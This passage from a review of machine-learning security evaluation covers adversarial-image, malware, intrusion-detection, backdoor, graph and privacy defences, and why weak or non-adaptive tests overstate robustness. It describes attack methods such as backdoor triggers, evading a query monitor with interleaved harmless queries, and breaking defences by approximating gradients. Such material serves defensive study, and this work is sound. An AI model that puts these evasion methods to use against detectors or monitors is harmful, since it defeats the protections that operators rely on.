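Pintor and colleagues also ran the two versions of Auto-PGD separately. The detector of adversarial images had 3% accuracy against the version using cross-entropy loss and 68% against the other, even though the other version's loss had been more reliable in Croce and Hein's tests. AutoAttack would count the lower result, but a tester who ran only one version could have overstated the detector's accuracy by 65 points.

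Other researchers had already broken most of these defences, so the study is better evidence that the indicators recognise known faults than that they would detect new ones. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may succeed even when no indicator is triggered. They also have no automatic way to make an attack adaptive, so testers must make some of the repairs themselves.

In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues tested attacks by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack could find it. For each image, they replaced only the defended network's last layer with a new two-class layer. They trained this layer to put the image and its close surroundings in one class and at least one point at the edge of the budget in the other. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so an attack that misses it on many images is too weak to measure the original network's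 robustness.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that had later broken those defences passed it. Most of the designers would therefore have learned from the test, before publication, that their evaluations were too weak, without anyone inventing a better attack first. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a planted adversarial example may be easier to find than those that remain in the defended model. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also measure how often random guessing finds the planted example.

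### When the fault is in the code

A single programming error can account for all of a defence's reported robustness. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre. In *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2024) saw clear signs of masked gradients in Sabre's results and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

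Sabre's designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. This component contained a second bug, and when Carlini changed one more line, accuracy fell below the baseline. The designers changed the defence again, and Carlini brought accuracy back to 0% by disabling one line during the attack. The public code let Carlini find bugs that reviewers could hardly have found by reading the paper.

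Attack code also has bugs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Every attack had the same limit on how many times it could query the network or calculate a gradient.

AttackBench plots a model's robust accuracy under each attack against the perturbation budget. It also plots a second curve, the lowest accuracy that any attack in the collection reached at each budget. An attack's score, called its optimality, depends on the area between the two curves and is 100% if the attack matches the best result at every budget. Because the score is relative to the other attacks in the collection, even an attack that scores 100% may have missed some adversarial images.

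Auto-PGD makes up half of AutoAttack, and its inventors designed it so that testers would not have to tune it. On CIFAR-10, its optimality was 90.9% in the AdvLib software library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A paper that reports "accuracy under Auto-PGD" without naming the software therefore omits important information.

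### What CIFAR-10 can and cannot show

CIFAR-10 has become a narrow basis for claims about robustness in general, though it has not become outdated in the way KDD'99 did. The leading network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, 5,000 times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024), extra images sustained the records on CIFAR-10, while impressive results on ImageNet came from larger models.

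Progress on CIFAR-10 only partly carries over to ImageNet. Adversarial training leads on both, and one method that combines two networks ranked sixth on CIFAR-10 and fourth on ImageNet. But networks built on one set of design principles for robustness ranked fourth on CIFAR-10, with 71.07%, and 17th on ImageNet, with 48.94%. These two results are hard to compare because the CIFAR-10 network was trained with 50 million synthetic images and the ImageNet leaders use different network designs.

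Researchers also know less about ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) write that earlier work had concentrated on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10. They found that minor changes to a network's design made it significantly more robust on ImageNet. The most notable change was replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers.

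ImageNet tests take a lot of computation, so they tend to be small. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images, and their network scored about 28%. With that score and sample size, the random choice of images can shift the result by almost three points either way. Xie (2025), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation with Stronger Individual Attacks*, built a set of a million images partly to measure how far small tests differ from large ones. The first two entries in the ImageNet list are 0.12 points apart, which would be six images in a test of 5,000.

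Bartoldson and colleagues questioned whether a perfect score on CIFAR-10 is possible. They measured how accuracy under attack grows with network size and the amount and quality of training data. The trend levels off at about 90%, and they conclude that far exceeding their own record with much larger models would be impractical.

They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. RobustBench's organisers had chosen budgets meant to prevent this, but a CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so a shift of 8 in every pixel can blur what little detail it has.

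This is an exception to the rule that attacks can only overstate robustness. The leading network loses about 26 points in total, counting both its errors on unaltered images and those caused by the attack. If the 90% estimate is right, even a better classifier should not be expected to avoid losing about ten of those points. This matters little for the defences whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced to almost zero, but it makes the remaining differences at the top of the list harder to interpret.

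### A minimum standard that can become a target

The organisers of RobustBench argue for a fixed suite because adaptive tests take a lot of time and are impossible to standardise, since each is different by definition. They argue that a fixed suite is mostly accurate enough for models that meet the entry rules, and the small corrections for the eleven adversarially trained networks support this.

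Critics object that a fixed suite covers only the attacks someone thought to include. Talluri's review cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It also cites MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When only the worst attack was counted each time, the models did worse than random guessing. Much of that second result comes from widening the threat model, so it shows that a high rank implies little about other changes, but not that AutoAttack's figures are wrong for the changes it covers.

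Attacks can also overfit to a benchmark. *RobustBench* notes that researchers usually tested new attacks on just two well-known defended models per dataset, and that some attacks may have overfit to those two. Its collection of more than 80 models lets researchers test attacks more broadly.

The four added components are the strongest argument against relying on AutoAttack alone. Each appeared to improve a network by between 1.0 and 4.7 points, but AutoAttack overstated the network's accuracy by between 2.2 and 7.1 points, which in every case was more than the claimed improvement. A low AutoAttack score is enough to reject a defence, but confirming a gain of a few points from a new component requires an attack designed for that component. Agents that can write attacks have since made this easier.

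## Malware and traffic: tests in time order and attacks that work in practice, 2019 to 2026

Malware and network traffic detectors are harder to test than image classifiers. Malicious programs change from month to month, so a detector's score depends on when the test programs appeared. An attacker also needs a program that runs, or traffic that a network can carry, but many researchers change only the numbers the detector receives.

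### Training on apps from the future

Researchers often score malware detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle a collection of programs, divide it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. If the collection covers several years, the detector trains on some programs newer than the ones it is tested on, which can't happen in real use. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs. After shuffling, nearly every family has members in the training data, so the detector is seldom tested on a new family.

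*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018; presented at a security conference in 2019) measured this effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It re-tested two well-known detectors: Drebin, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid, which uses the calls between functions.

They scored the detectors by F1, which combines recall, the share of malware a detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

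F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Order of the data | Malware in training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The last row is the realistic one, because estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%. The MaMaDroid paper had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware.

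When 90% of the apps are malware, the detectors' F1 scores hardly fall even with the data in time order, because a trivial program can then get a high F1. A program that labels every app as malware has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9, which gives an F1 of 0.95, about the same as either detector. When 10% of the apps are malware, the same program's F1 is 0.18.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test:

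- Every training app is older than every test app.
- The malware and the harmless apps in each test period come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test data matches the best estimate for real use.

The second condition matters because researchers often take malware from one source and harmless apps from another. If the malware is older, a detector can learn to recognise old apps, for instance by their lack of newer Android functions. Mismatched dates raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in this study, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in an extended version of the paper that used data up to 2018 (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024).

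### Measuring the decay

A single score for a two-year test doesn't show when the detector began to fail. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate F1 separately for each month and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call the area under time (AUT):

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σₖ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] ÷ 2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

Here f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. If F1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.7 and 0.5, and the AUT is their mean, 0.6. A detector that made no mistakes would have an AUT of 1.

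Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features, 0.58 for Drebin itself and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid did worst, although its best score in the original papers was the highest of the three.

The neural network's lead did not last when Kan and colleagues extended the test to 259,230 apps and 48 months. With shuffled data, Drebin scored 0.85 and the neural network 0.84, but their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. The network was slightly ahead for the first two years (0.64 against 0.61) and slightly behind for the next two (0.36 against 0.39). In the last three months both were below 0.15. Even a test in time order can mislead if it ends too soon, and Kan and colleagues withdrew the suggestion that deep learning ages better.

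These figures assume that nobody updates the detector, so they are too pessimistic for a product whose makers retrain it. Pendlebury and colleagues also simulated retraining Drebin each month on expert labels for the 1% of new apps it classified with the least confidence. This took 709 labels over two years and raised the AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 new apps raised it to 0.82, still below the 0.91 from shuffled data.

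### Changing numbers or changing a program

A detector converts each program or traffic flow into a list of feature values. When an attacker changes pixel values in an image test, the result is still an image, but a list of altered feature values may not correspond to any program.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues distinguish attacks in feature space, which change the list of features, from attacks in problem space, which change the real object. They work out the conditions under which a problem-space attack exists and introduce side-effect features, which link the two spaces. For example, if an attacker adds a function call to an app, the code needed to make the call work may change several other features, whether or not those changes help the attack.

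Network flows have similar constraints. Suppose a flow carries 10,000 bytes in 5 seconds, so its rate is 2,000 bytes per second. A feature-space attack might double the duration but leave the byte count and rate unchanged. No real flow could have those values, because 10,000 bytes in 10 seconds is 1,000 bytes per second.

If a tester counts such impossible flows as successful attacks, the detector looks weaker than it is. A test can also make the detector look stronger than it is. A malware author may be able to add large amounts of harmless code with little effort, but a test with a small perturbation budget excludes such changes, so a detector can pass without facing them. A defence may also catch altered inputs only because they are impossible. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, describe a defence that adds new features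 calculated from the existing ones. An attack that ignores this relationship usually breaks it, and the defence catches the attack. Real traffic would satisfy the relationship automatically, because the detector would calculate both sets of features from it.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, which Abdulhamid Zaro published in November 2026, found that unrealistic attacks made one neural network look too weak and another too strong on the same data. Zaro checked flows altered by the attacks against eight arithmetic relationships that always hold in real flows. On average, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke at least one relationship, depending on the attack and the budget. When Zaro repeated the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step, the first network's worst-case detection rate rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, and the second's fell from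 94.6% to 93.2%. These shifts are small and could partly be chance. The rates for two detectors built from decision trees did not change.

Even the repaired flows may not match any real sequence of packets. The only sure test is to generate the traffic, send it and run the detector on the result.

### How old the tables are

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on models for tabular data, such as flow records, card payments and loan applications. Of these, 44 tried in some way to keep the altered records possible. Only 13 dealt with all three kinds of constraint: features the attacker can't change, limits on the values a feature can take, and relationships between features.

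The studies used 61 datasets, 12 of them published before 2010. The oldest is a set of measurements of iris flowers from 1936. Age alone is a crude guide to whether a dataset is outdated, since these measurements still describe irises accurately. They are a poor security benchmark because nobody has a motive to evade an iris classifier. Spambase, a collection of emails from 1999, is a better example of an outdated dataset because spammers have since changed their methods.

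More than half of the datasets were used in only one study, and 12 studies used a single dataset, so the reported success rates are hard to compare. Only 19 studies tried their attack on a defended model, and 15 of those tried just one defence. A designer who tests a new defence with one of these attacks will often be using one that nobody has shown to work against any defence.

### A layered defence from 2026

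In March 2026, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues proposed a two-layer defence in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They tested it on NSL-KDD, whose traffic dates from 1998, and UNSW-NB15, from 2015. The first layer combines the outputs of seven standard classifiers, and the team also trained it on altered attacks. If it classifies a connection as harmless, the second layer checks the decision with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce ordinary traffic. A connection that the autoencoder reproduces badly triggers an alarm.

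The attacks were not adaptive, because the team did not craft them against the finished defence. The first was the single-step gradient attack of 2014, run on a separate small neural network. For the second, they trained a generator to produce altered attacks that would fool another network and three simple classifiers. They also used examples from the same two methods to train the defence. They mention training on one method and testing on the other, which is a fairer check, but their results tables do not separate those runs.

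Adversarial training raised the two-layer system's detection rate from 77.8% to 93.0% on NSL-KDD and from 86.2% to almost 100% on UNSW-NB15. The simpler comparison classifiers had no adversarial training, but one of them, which labels each connection by its nearest neighbours in the training data, still had a higher F1 than the defence under both attacks on UNSW-NB15.

Some of the results also suggest that the gradient attack did not work. On NSL-KDD, the defence's F1 rose from 84.2% on unmodified traffic to 89.2% under this attack. Adversarial training can't be the whole reason, because the nearest-neighbour classifier also improved, from 77.1% to 83.6%. An attacker can always send the original traffic, so an alteration that makes detection easier is useless. The rise might come from a different share of attacks in the altered test data, as it did for the Android detectors, but then the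 two scores would not be comparable.

An adaptive tester would look for attack traffic that the first layer accepts and the autoencoder reproduces well. Several of the classifiers have no useful gradient, so the tester would have to try changes and watch the defence's scores. Until someone does this, the results show only that the defence catches most of what two particular programs produced from old traffic.

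### Altered attacks and new attacks

Some researchers use altered copies of known attacks in place of zero-day attacks, meaning attacks the detector has never seen. Zaro planned to do the same, and added a test on unseen attack families only to confirm that the substitute was reasonable. The detectors did so much worse on the unseen families that the difference became the subject of the study.

Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017. Each had an alarm threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless flows. In the first test, several attacks altered known malicious flows, changing only the 42 of 82 features that a sender can influence. The attacks were allowed to roughly double the value of a typical feature. In the second test, Zaro left each of six attack families out of the training data in turn, retrained the detector and tested it on the missing family.

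| Detector | Altered flows detected, strongest attack | Flows from unseen families detected, average |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (decision trees) | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 94.6% | 22.8% |

An altered flow stays close to the original attack, while a new family can look entirely different. All four detectors caught floods from many machines at once even though they hadn't trained on them, probably because the training data still included floods from a single machine. XGBoost caught only 10% of port scans. Some results also depended heavily on which flows were sampled for training. The FT-Transformer caught 88% of the unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four.

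A weak attack could produce the same gap by making the figures in the first column too high. Zaro ruled this out for the decision trees with an exact search, which proved that at least 99.8% of the flows it covered had no successful alteration within the budget. The neural networks' figures are less certain. A black-box search cut the 1D-CNN's detection rate to 90.9%, while white-box PGD cut it only to 97.0%. When a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, it is a warning sign of masked gradients, although here the two attacks ran on different samples of flows. Better attacks would probably narrow the gap for the neural networks, but it is more than 60 points wide.

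Time order affected the results even within this five-day dataset. When Zaro trained the 1D-CNN on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and tested it on the rest, it detected 80.3% of altered flows, down from 90.9% with shuffled data. Shuffling had therefore inflated both the ordinary score and the robustness score.

On a corrected 2018 dataset, the gap between the two tests ranged from 16 to 68 points across the three detectors Zaro tried. Both datasets are now old, so these percentages are not estimates for a network in 2026. The comparison between the two tests is more likely to hold because both used the same detectors and data.

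### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The attacks in most robustness tests are very different from what criminals are known to do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made this objection in the title of a 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that this team could not identify a single attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack. The team also studied a working phishing-page detector and found a few pages designed to evade it. The people who made those pages had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, and none had used a published attack.

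*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model, because outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and its operators don't let them query it. The paper also argues that most defences against gradient attacks add a lot of overhead and achieve little on real networks.

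In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ask what must go wrong before an attack can begin. One published attack hides a hospital employee's improper look at a patient's records from a detector of unusual access. It assumes the employee has full access to the detector and knows all or much of the access log. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a week's log held about 82,500 entries, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about 140 of them. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector altogether.

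They argue that this leniency towards attacks harms defences. Reviewers expect a model to withstand, on its own, an attacker with unlimited attempts, and dismiss any defence that falls short. Real models sit behind account limits, logs and people who investigate alarms. A defence that only slows an attacker down could give those people time to act, but it would fail the usual test.

Their experiment with a query monitor supports part of this argument. PGD fooled an adversarially trained image classifier in all 100 trials, after an average of about 21 queries, which were nearly identical images sent in quick succession. When a monitor compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were too similar, PGD succeeded before detection in only 7 of 100 trials.

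The same experiment also shows why a monitor needs adaptive tests, since a static test would have greatly overstated this one's strength. When the attacker put 35 rounds of harmless queries between the malicious ones, PGD succeeded in 25 trials. With longer gaps, it succeeded almost every time. The monitor still made the attack harder, because the attacker had to send many more queries and guess how far back the monitor checked.

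The lack of gradient attacks in the past also does not show that they will not come. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Phishers who can get through by blurring a logo have no reason to try anything harder until a defence makes blurring ineffective.

Transferred attacks also let people use gradients without access to the target model's internals. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers found that the email security company Proofpoint was including its model's scores in message headers. The researchers sent many emails, trained their own copy of the model on the scores, and used white-box attacks on the copy to find messages that evaded the original. They were testing the system, but a criminal could have used the leak just as well.

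Gradients mainly speed up the attacker's search for a program that evades the detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as someone who tries random changes and keeps the best. If a gradient attack finds a working program that evades the detector, an attacker without gradients might also find it, given enough time. This argument fails when the gradient attack finds only a list of features that no real program could have.

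Much of the dispute is about which question a test should answer:

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unaltered recent data, in time order | How quickly does the detector get worse as ordinary attacks change? |
| Attack families missing from the training data | Can it catch a kind of attack it has not seen? |
| Simple tricks copied from real attackers | Does it stop the evasion that operators face today? |
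| Working programs or traffic from an adaptive attacker | Can a capable attacker get past it? |
| Worst-case changes to feature values | Is there any permitted change that fools the model, even one that nobody could carry out? |
| Adaptive attacks on the whole system, including its monitoring | How much time and effort does an attack take, and would anyone notice? |

An operator choosing a detector for next year most needs the first three. A designer who claims that a defence withstands informed attackers has to provide the fourth, and also the sixth if the claim depends on monitoring. The fifth is a useful substitute when building real attacks takes too many resources, provided the tester checks that the altered inputs could exist.

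Pendlebury and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as a deliberate worst case of concept drift, and they want researchers to correct the dates and proportions in their data before testing defences against such attacks. If MaMaDroid's F1 falls to 0.32 on newer malware that nobody altered to evade it, researchers learn little about how it would perform in practice by measuring its resistance to altered malware on shuffled data.

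## Backdoor, graph and privacy defences, 2018 to 2025

Research on backdoor defences has suffered from both faults at once. Designers test mostly on small, easy image collections and mostly against old attacks, according to Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers that propose such defences. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a security researchers' term for a critical survey.)

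The sample covers 181 backdoor-defence papers published between 2018 and 2025 at four leading security conferences and five leading AI conferences. The AI conferences account for 133 of them. It also includes two papers from elsewhere because later work often uses them for comparison. The sample otherwise excludes journals and other conferences, and its coverage of 2025 is incomplete. Less selective venues may well accept weaker tests, so testing across the whole field is probably worse than these figures suggest.

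| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Tested on ImageNet-1K, the usual version of ImageNet | about 20% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker, all papers | about 58% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker, AI conferences | about 55% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker, security conferences | about 67% |
| Released code | about 80% |
| Reported how long the defence takes to run | about 5% |

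The review is inconsistent in two places. Its introduction says that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, but the review itself counts such tests for 58% of defences. Its conclusion says that 73% of the defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while its introduction says that they were tested on one of these datasets, which doesn't rule out tests on others. The 58% is also a generous measure of good practice, because it includes any adaptive test, however weak. Most of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested in 2020 had also faced adaptive attacks before.

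The two most used attacks, BadNets and Blended, both date from 2017. BadNets uses a small fixed patch as its trigger, and Blended uses a faint picture laid over the whole image. None of the five most used attacks is newer than 2021. Abad and colleagues give that date for SIG, the newest of the five, but the paper they cite for it is about traces that backdoors leave in a network's weights, so SIG may be older. Few designers tried clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and would look normal to a person checking the data.

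### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests of 16 of the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates the patches to each other. They ran five attacks, poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training images, and included runs with no poisoning. The main experiments produced 2,798 completed runs and took more than 170 days of computing time.

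A backdoor defence has to stop the trigger from working and leave the model able to classify ordinary images. This table gives averages over networks and triggers, with 1% of the training images poisoned.

| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100: accuracy / attack success | ImageNet-1K: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Looks for a clean subset of the training data | 12.3% / 22.7% | 70.8% / 0.2% |
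| BadExpert | Tries to recognise inputs that contain a trigger | 82.1% / 73.9% | 76.8% / 57.3% |
| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to a part of the network, then replaces that part | 55.2% / 18.1% | 14.6% / 2.9% |
| I-BAU | Trains the model to ignore changes that mislead it on many images | 40.2% / 24.6% | 2.1% / 0.9% |
| NAD | Retrains the model to imitate a copy tuned on clean images | 64.5% / 33.2% | 0.1% / 50.0% |

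On MNIST, NAD kept 92% to 99% accuracy and held attack success to between 10% and 18%, but on ImageNet-1K its accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. PDB, which did best on MNIST along with NAD, did not finish on ImageNet-1K within ten hours. Only Metasift combined high accuracy with low attack success on ImageNet-1K, and it was one of the worst defences on CIFAR-100.

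I-BAU ruins models on ImageNet-1K. Because a ruined model seldom gives the attacker's chosen answer, the attack success rate with I-BAU is almost as low as with Metasift. Accuracy on clean images would reveal the damage, but only about 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported it. A ruined model can also produce a high attack success rate. With NAD, the rate was 50% on ImageNet-1K even when nobody had poisoned the data, probably because some of the damaged models gave every image the same label, which happened to be the target.

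NAD, I-BAU and a defence called Reback lost nearly all their accuracy on ImageNet-1K with all four networks, while Metasift kept 66% to 80%. The choice of network therefore could not explain the collapse. The trigger also made little difference. Metasift held attack success to 0.7% or less against BadNets, Blended and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The other two attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, hardly worked on ImageNet-1K even without a defence. The attacks had not become stronger either, since BadNets succeeded almost every time against undefended networks on MNIST but only about 80% of the time on ImageNet-1K.

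On CIFAR-100, how well a defence worked depended on both the network and the trigger. Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% on one convolutional network but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. NAD and PDB almost eliminated some simple triggers while keeping 60% to 70% accuracy, but Narcissus, a clean-label attack, got past many defences. A designer who tested only on MNIST would have missed how much the trigger matters, because it hardly affected the results there.

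The defences' settings may explain part of their failure on ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its published defaults, which most designers had found by experiment, and they concede that they probably underestimated several defences. Some might work better with other settings, but whoever deploys a defence usually doesn't know what the backdoor looks like and so can't tune the settings against it. Results also varied by chance. When the team repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a defence works.

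The computation required also explains why some defences look better on small datasets. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, searches for a possible trigger separately for each class, so it needs ten searches on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-1K. For this reason, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested it only on CIFAR-10. The paper compared 16 ways of removing backdoors in 122,236 experiments, with eight attacks, three datasets and four networks. Most of the newer methods did not do substantially better overall than two of the earliest.

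Changing the dataset can weaken an attack as well as a defence. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran ten backdoor attacks on four datasets. The Adap-Patch attack was designed to make poisoned images resemble clean ones in the network's internal representations, where many defences search for them. With 0.3% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, 3.0% on CIFAR-100 and 0.26% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A defence that did nothing would therefore appear to stop it on Tiny-ImageNet. Testers need to report how often each attack succeeds without the defence, but Abad and colleagues found that many papers omit this.

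Attack designers have also tested their attacks too leniently. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) ran 12 backdoor attacks against 17 defences and found that defences which inspect a network's weights easily stopped the most advanced "stealthy" attacks. Their designers had focused on hiding the trigger in the image or in the network's internal response to it, and had seldom tested the attacks against this kind of defence.

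The re-test by Abad and colleagues is mainly evidence about how the choice of dataset affects results. It used five published attacks without tailoring them to each defence, so even Metasift's result on ImageNet-1K is a best case. Two other studies, one on graphs and one on privacy, tested defences against adapted attacks.

### Graph defences and second-hand attacks

A graph neural network classifies an item using its features and those of the items linked to it. In a citation network, for example, it can predict a paper's topic from the words in that paper and in the papers connected to it by citations. An attacker can cause mistakes by adding or removing links, either before training (poisoning) or afterwards (evasion). The perturbation budget is the maximum number of links the attacker may change.

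*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 49 defences and found that hardly any had been tested against an adaptive attack. The usual test transferred an attack designed for an undefended network, which makes the comparison between the two networks unfair because the attack was not adapted to the defence.

The researchers sorted the 49 defences by method and attacked seven, usually the most cited of each type. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so the results are better evidence about popular defences than results from a set chosen to illustrate mistakes. They also tuned each defence to be as robust as they could make it without losing accuracy on unattacked data.

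To summarise results over many budgets, they plotted accuracy c(b) under the strongest attack with budget b. They compared this with a, the accuracy of a simple network that ignores the links altogether and so can't be fooled by changes to them. The score is based on the area between the two,

∫ [c(b) − a] db, from b = 0 to the budget at which c(b) falls to a.

Beyond that budget, users would do better to throw the links away. Mujkanovic and colleagues scale the area so that 0 means no better than ignoring the links and 1 means perfect accuracy. These are the scores for evasion attacks on Cora ML, a citation network of 2,485 papers:

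| Network | Attack built on the undefended network | Attack built for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0.21 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 |

All seven defences appear to improve on the undefended network when tested with attacks that were not designed for them, but under adaptive attacks three are worse than no defence, one is level and two are barely better. Only Soft-Median-GDC, which combines the information from a node's neighbours in a way that limits the influence of outliers, remains clearly better. Under poisoning, however, it scores 0.12, the same as the undefended network. Averaged across both datasets and all kinds of attack, adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by about 40%.

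Several of the designers had studied the false links that one existing attack, usually Nettack, added to a graph, and built a filter for something that set those links apart. Nettack tends to link papers with little in common, so Jaccard-GCN deletes links between papers whose features overlap less than a set threshold. The overlap is the number of features two papers share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If each has three features and they share two, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. An attacker who knows the threshold adds only links that pass it. Mujkanovic and colleagues got a first version of this attack working in about half an hour.

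SVD-GCN took them three days. It replaces the table of links, A, with a simplified table that keeps only the strongest patterns in A, because Nettack's false links mostly disappear in the process. The gradient through this step is too unstable to guide an attack. Like Athalye and colleagues in 2018, the researchers replaced the awkward step with an approximation while searching for changes D to the table:

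simplified(A + D) ≈ simplified(A) + D ∘ W.

Here W is an estimate of how much of each change will survive the simplification, and ∘ means multiplying the tables entry by entry. Links to well-connected papers survive best, so the attack targeted those. Altering 5% of the links after training cut accuracy to 9%. SVD-GCN's original evaluation had included an adaptive attack that did much less damage, although it wasn't limited to adding and removing whole links.

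*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* left out adversarial training. Its appendices explain that adversarial training on a graph an attacker has already poisoned may reinforce the damage. Testing it properly would also require simulating many attacks within every training run.

The study's data are also limited. Nearly all its results come from Cora ML and Citeseer, a network of 2,110 papers, because most of the defences can't handle much larger graphs. Designers of defences have mostly tested on the same two networks. GRAND held up well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML, so results on a third network might differ again.

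Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their attacks so that designers can test new defences on them. If any of these graphs removes a defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust and the designer doesn't need to build a new attack to show it. Passing means much less and could mislead, because the stored graphs are static attacks that aren't adapted to the new defence. SVD-GCN, for example, never scored below 0.25 under attacks built for the other networks, but the attack built for it brought its score down to 0.02.

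### Privacy defences and the most exposed records

In privacy research, the choice of which records to measure can also hide a leak. Membership inference attacks try to identify the records used in training. Testers usually report the share of training records that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-training records.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, use a deliberately absurd defence to show the problem with averaging an attack's success over all records. The defence reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a test with 50,000 records, that leak adds at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points, to the attack's average success. The defence therefore passes the usual test although it gives that person no privacy, and it would look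 even better with more records.

Ordinary models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, the most common image set in both this field and research on adversarial images. The attack identified about 4% of the training images on average, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. A network can't infer a wrong label from other images, so it has to memorise the mislabelled one.

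Because training thousands of networks to test one defence is impractical, Aerni and colleagues planted 500 "canaries", records chosen to be as exposed as the worst real ones, and trained 64 networks with a random half of the canaries in each. Using the 500 most exposed real images would have given 63% instead of 99.9%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled images came close to the true worst case.

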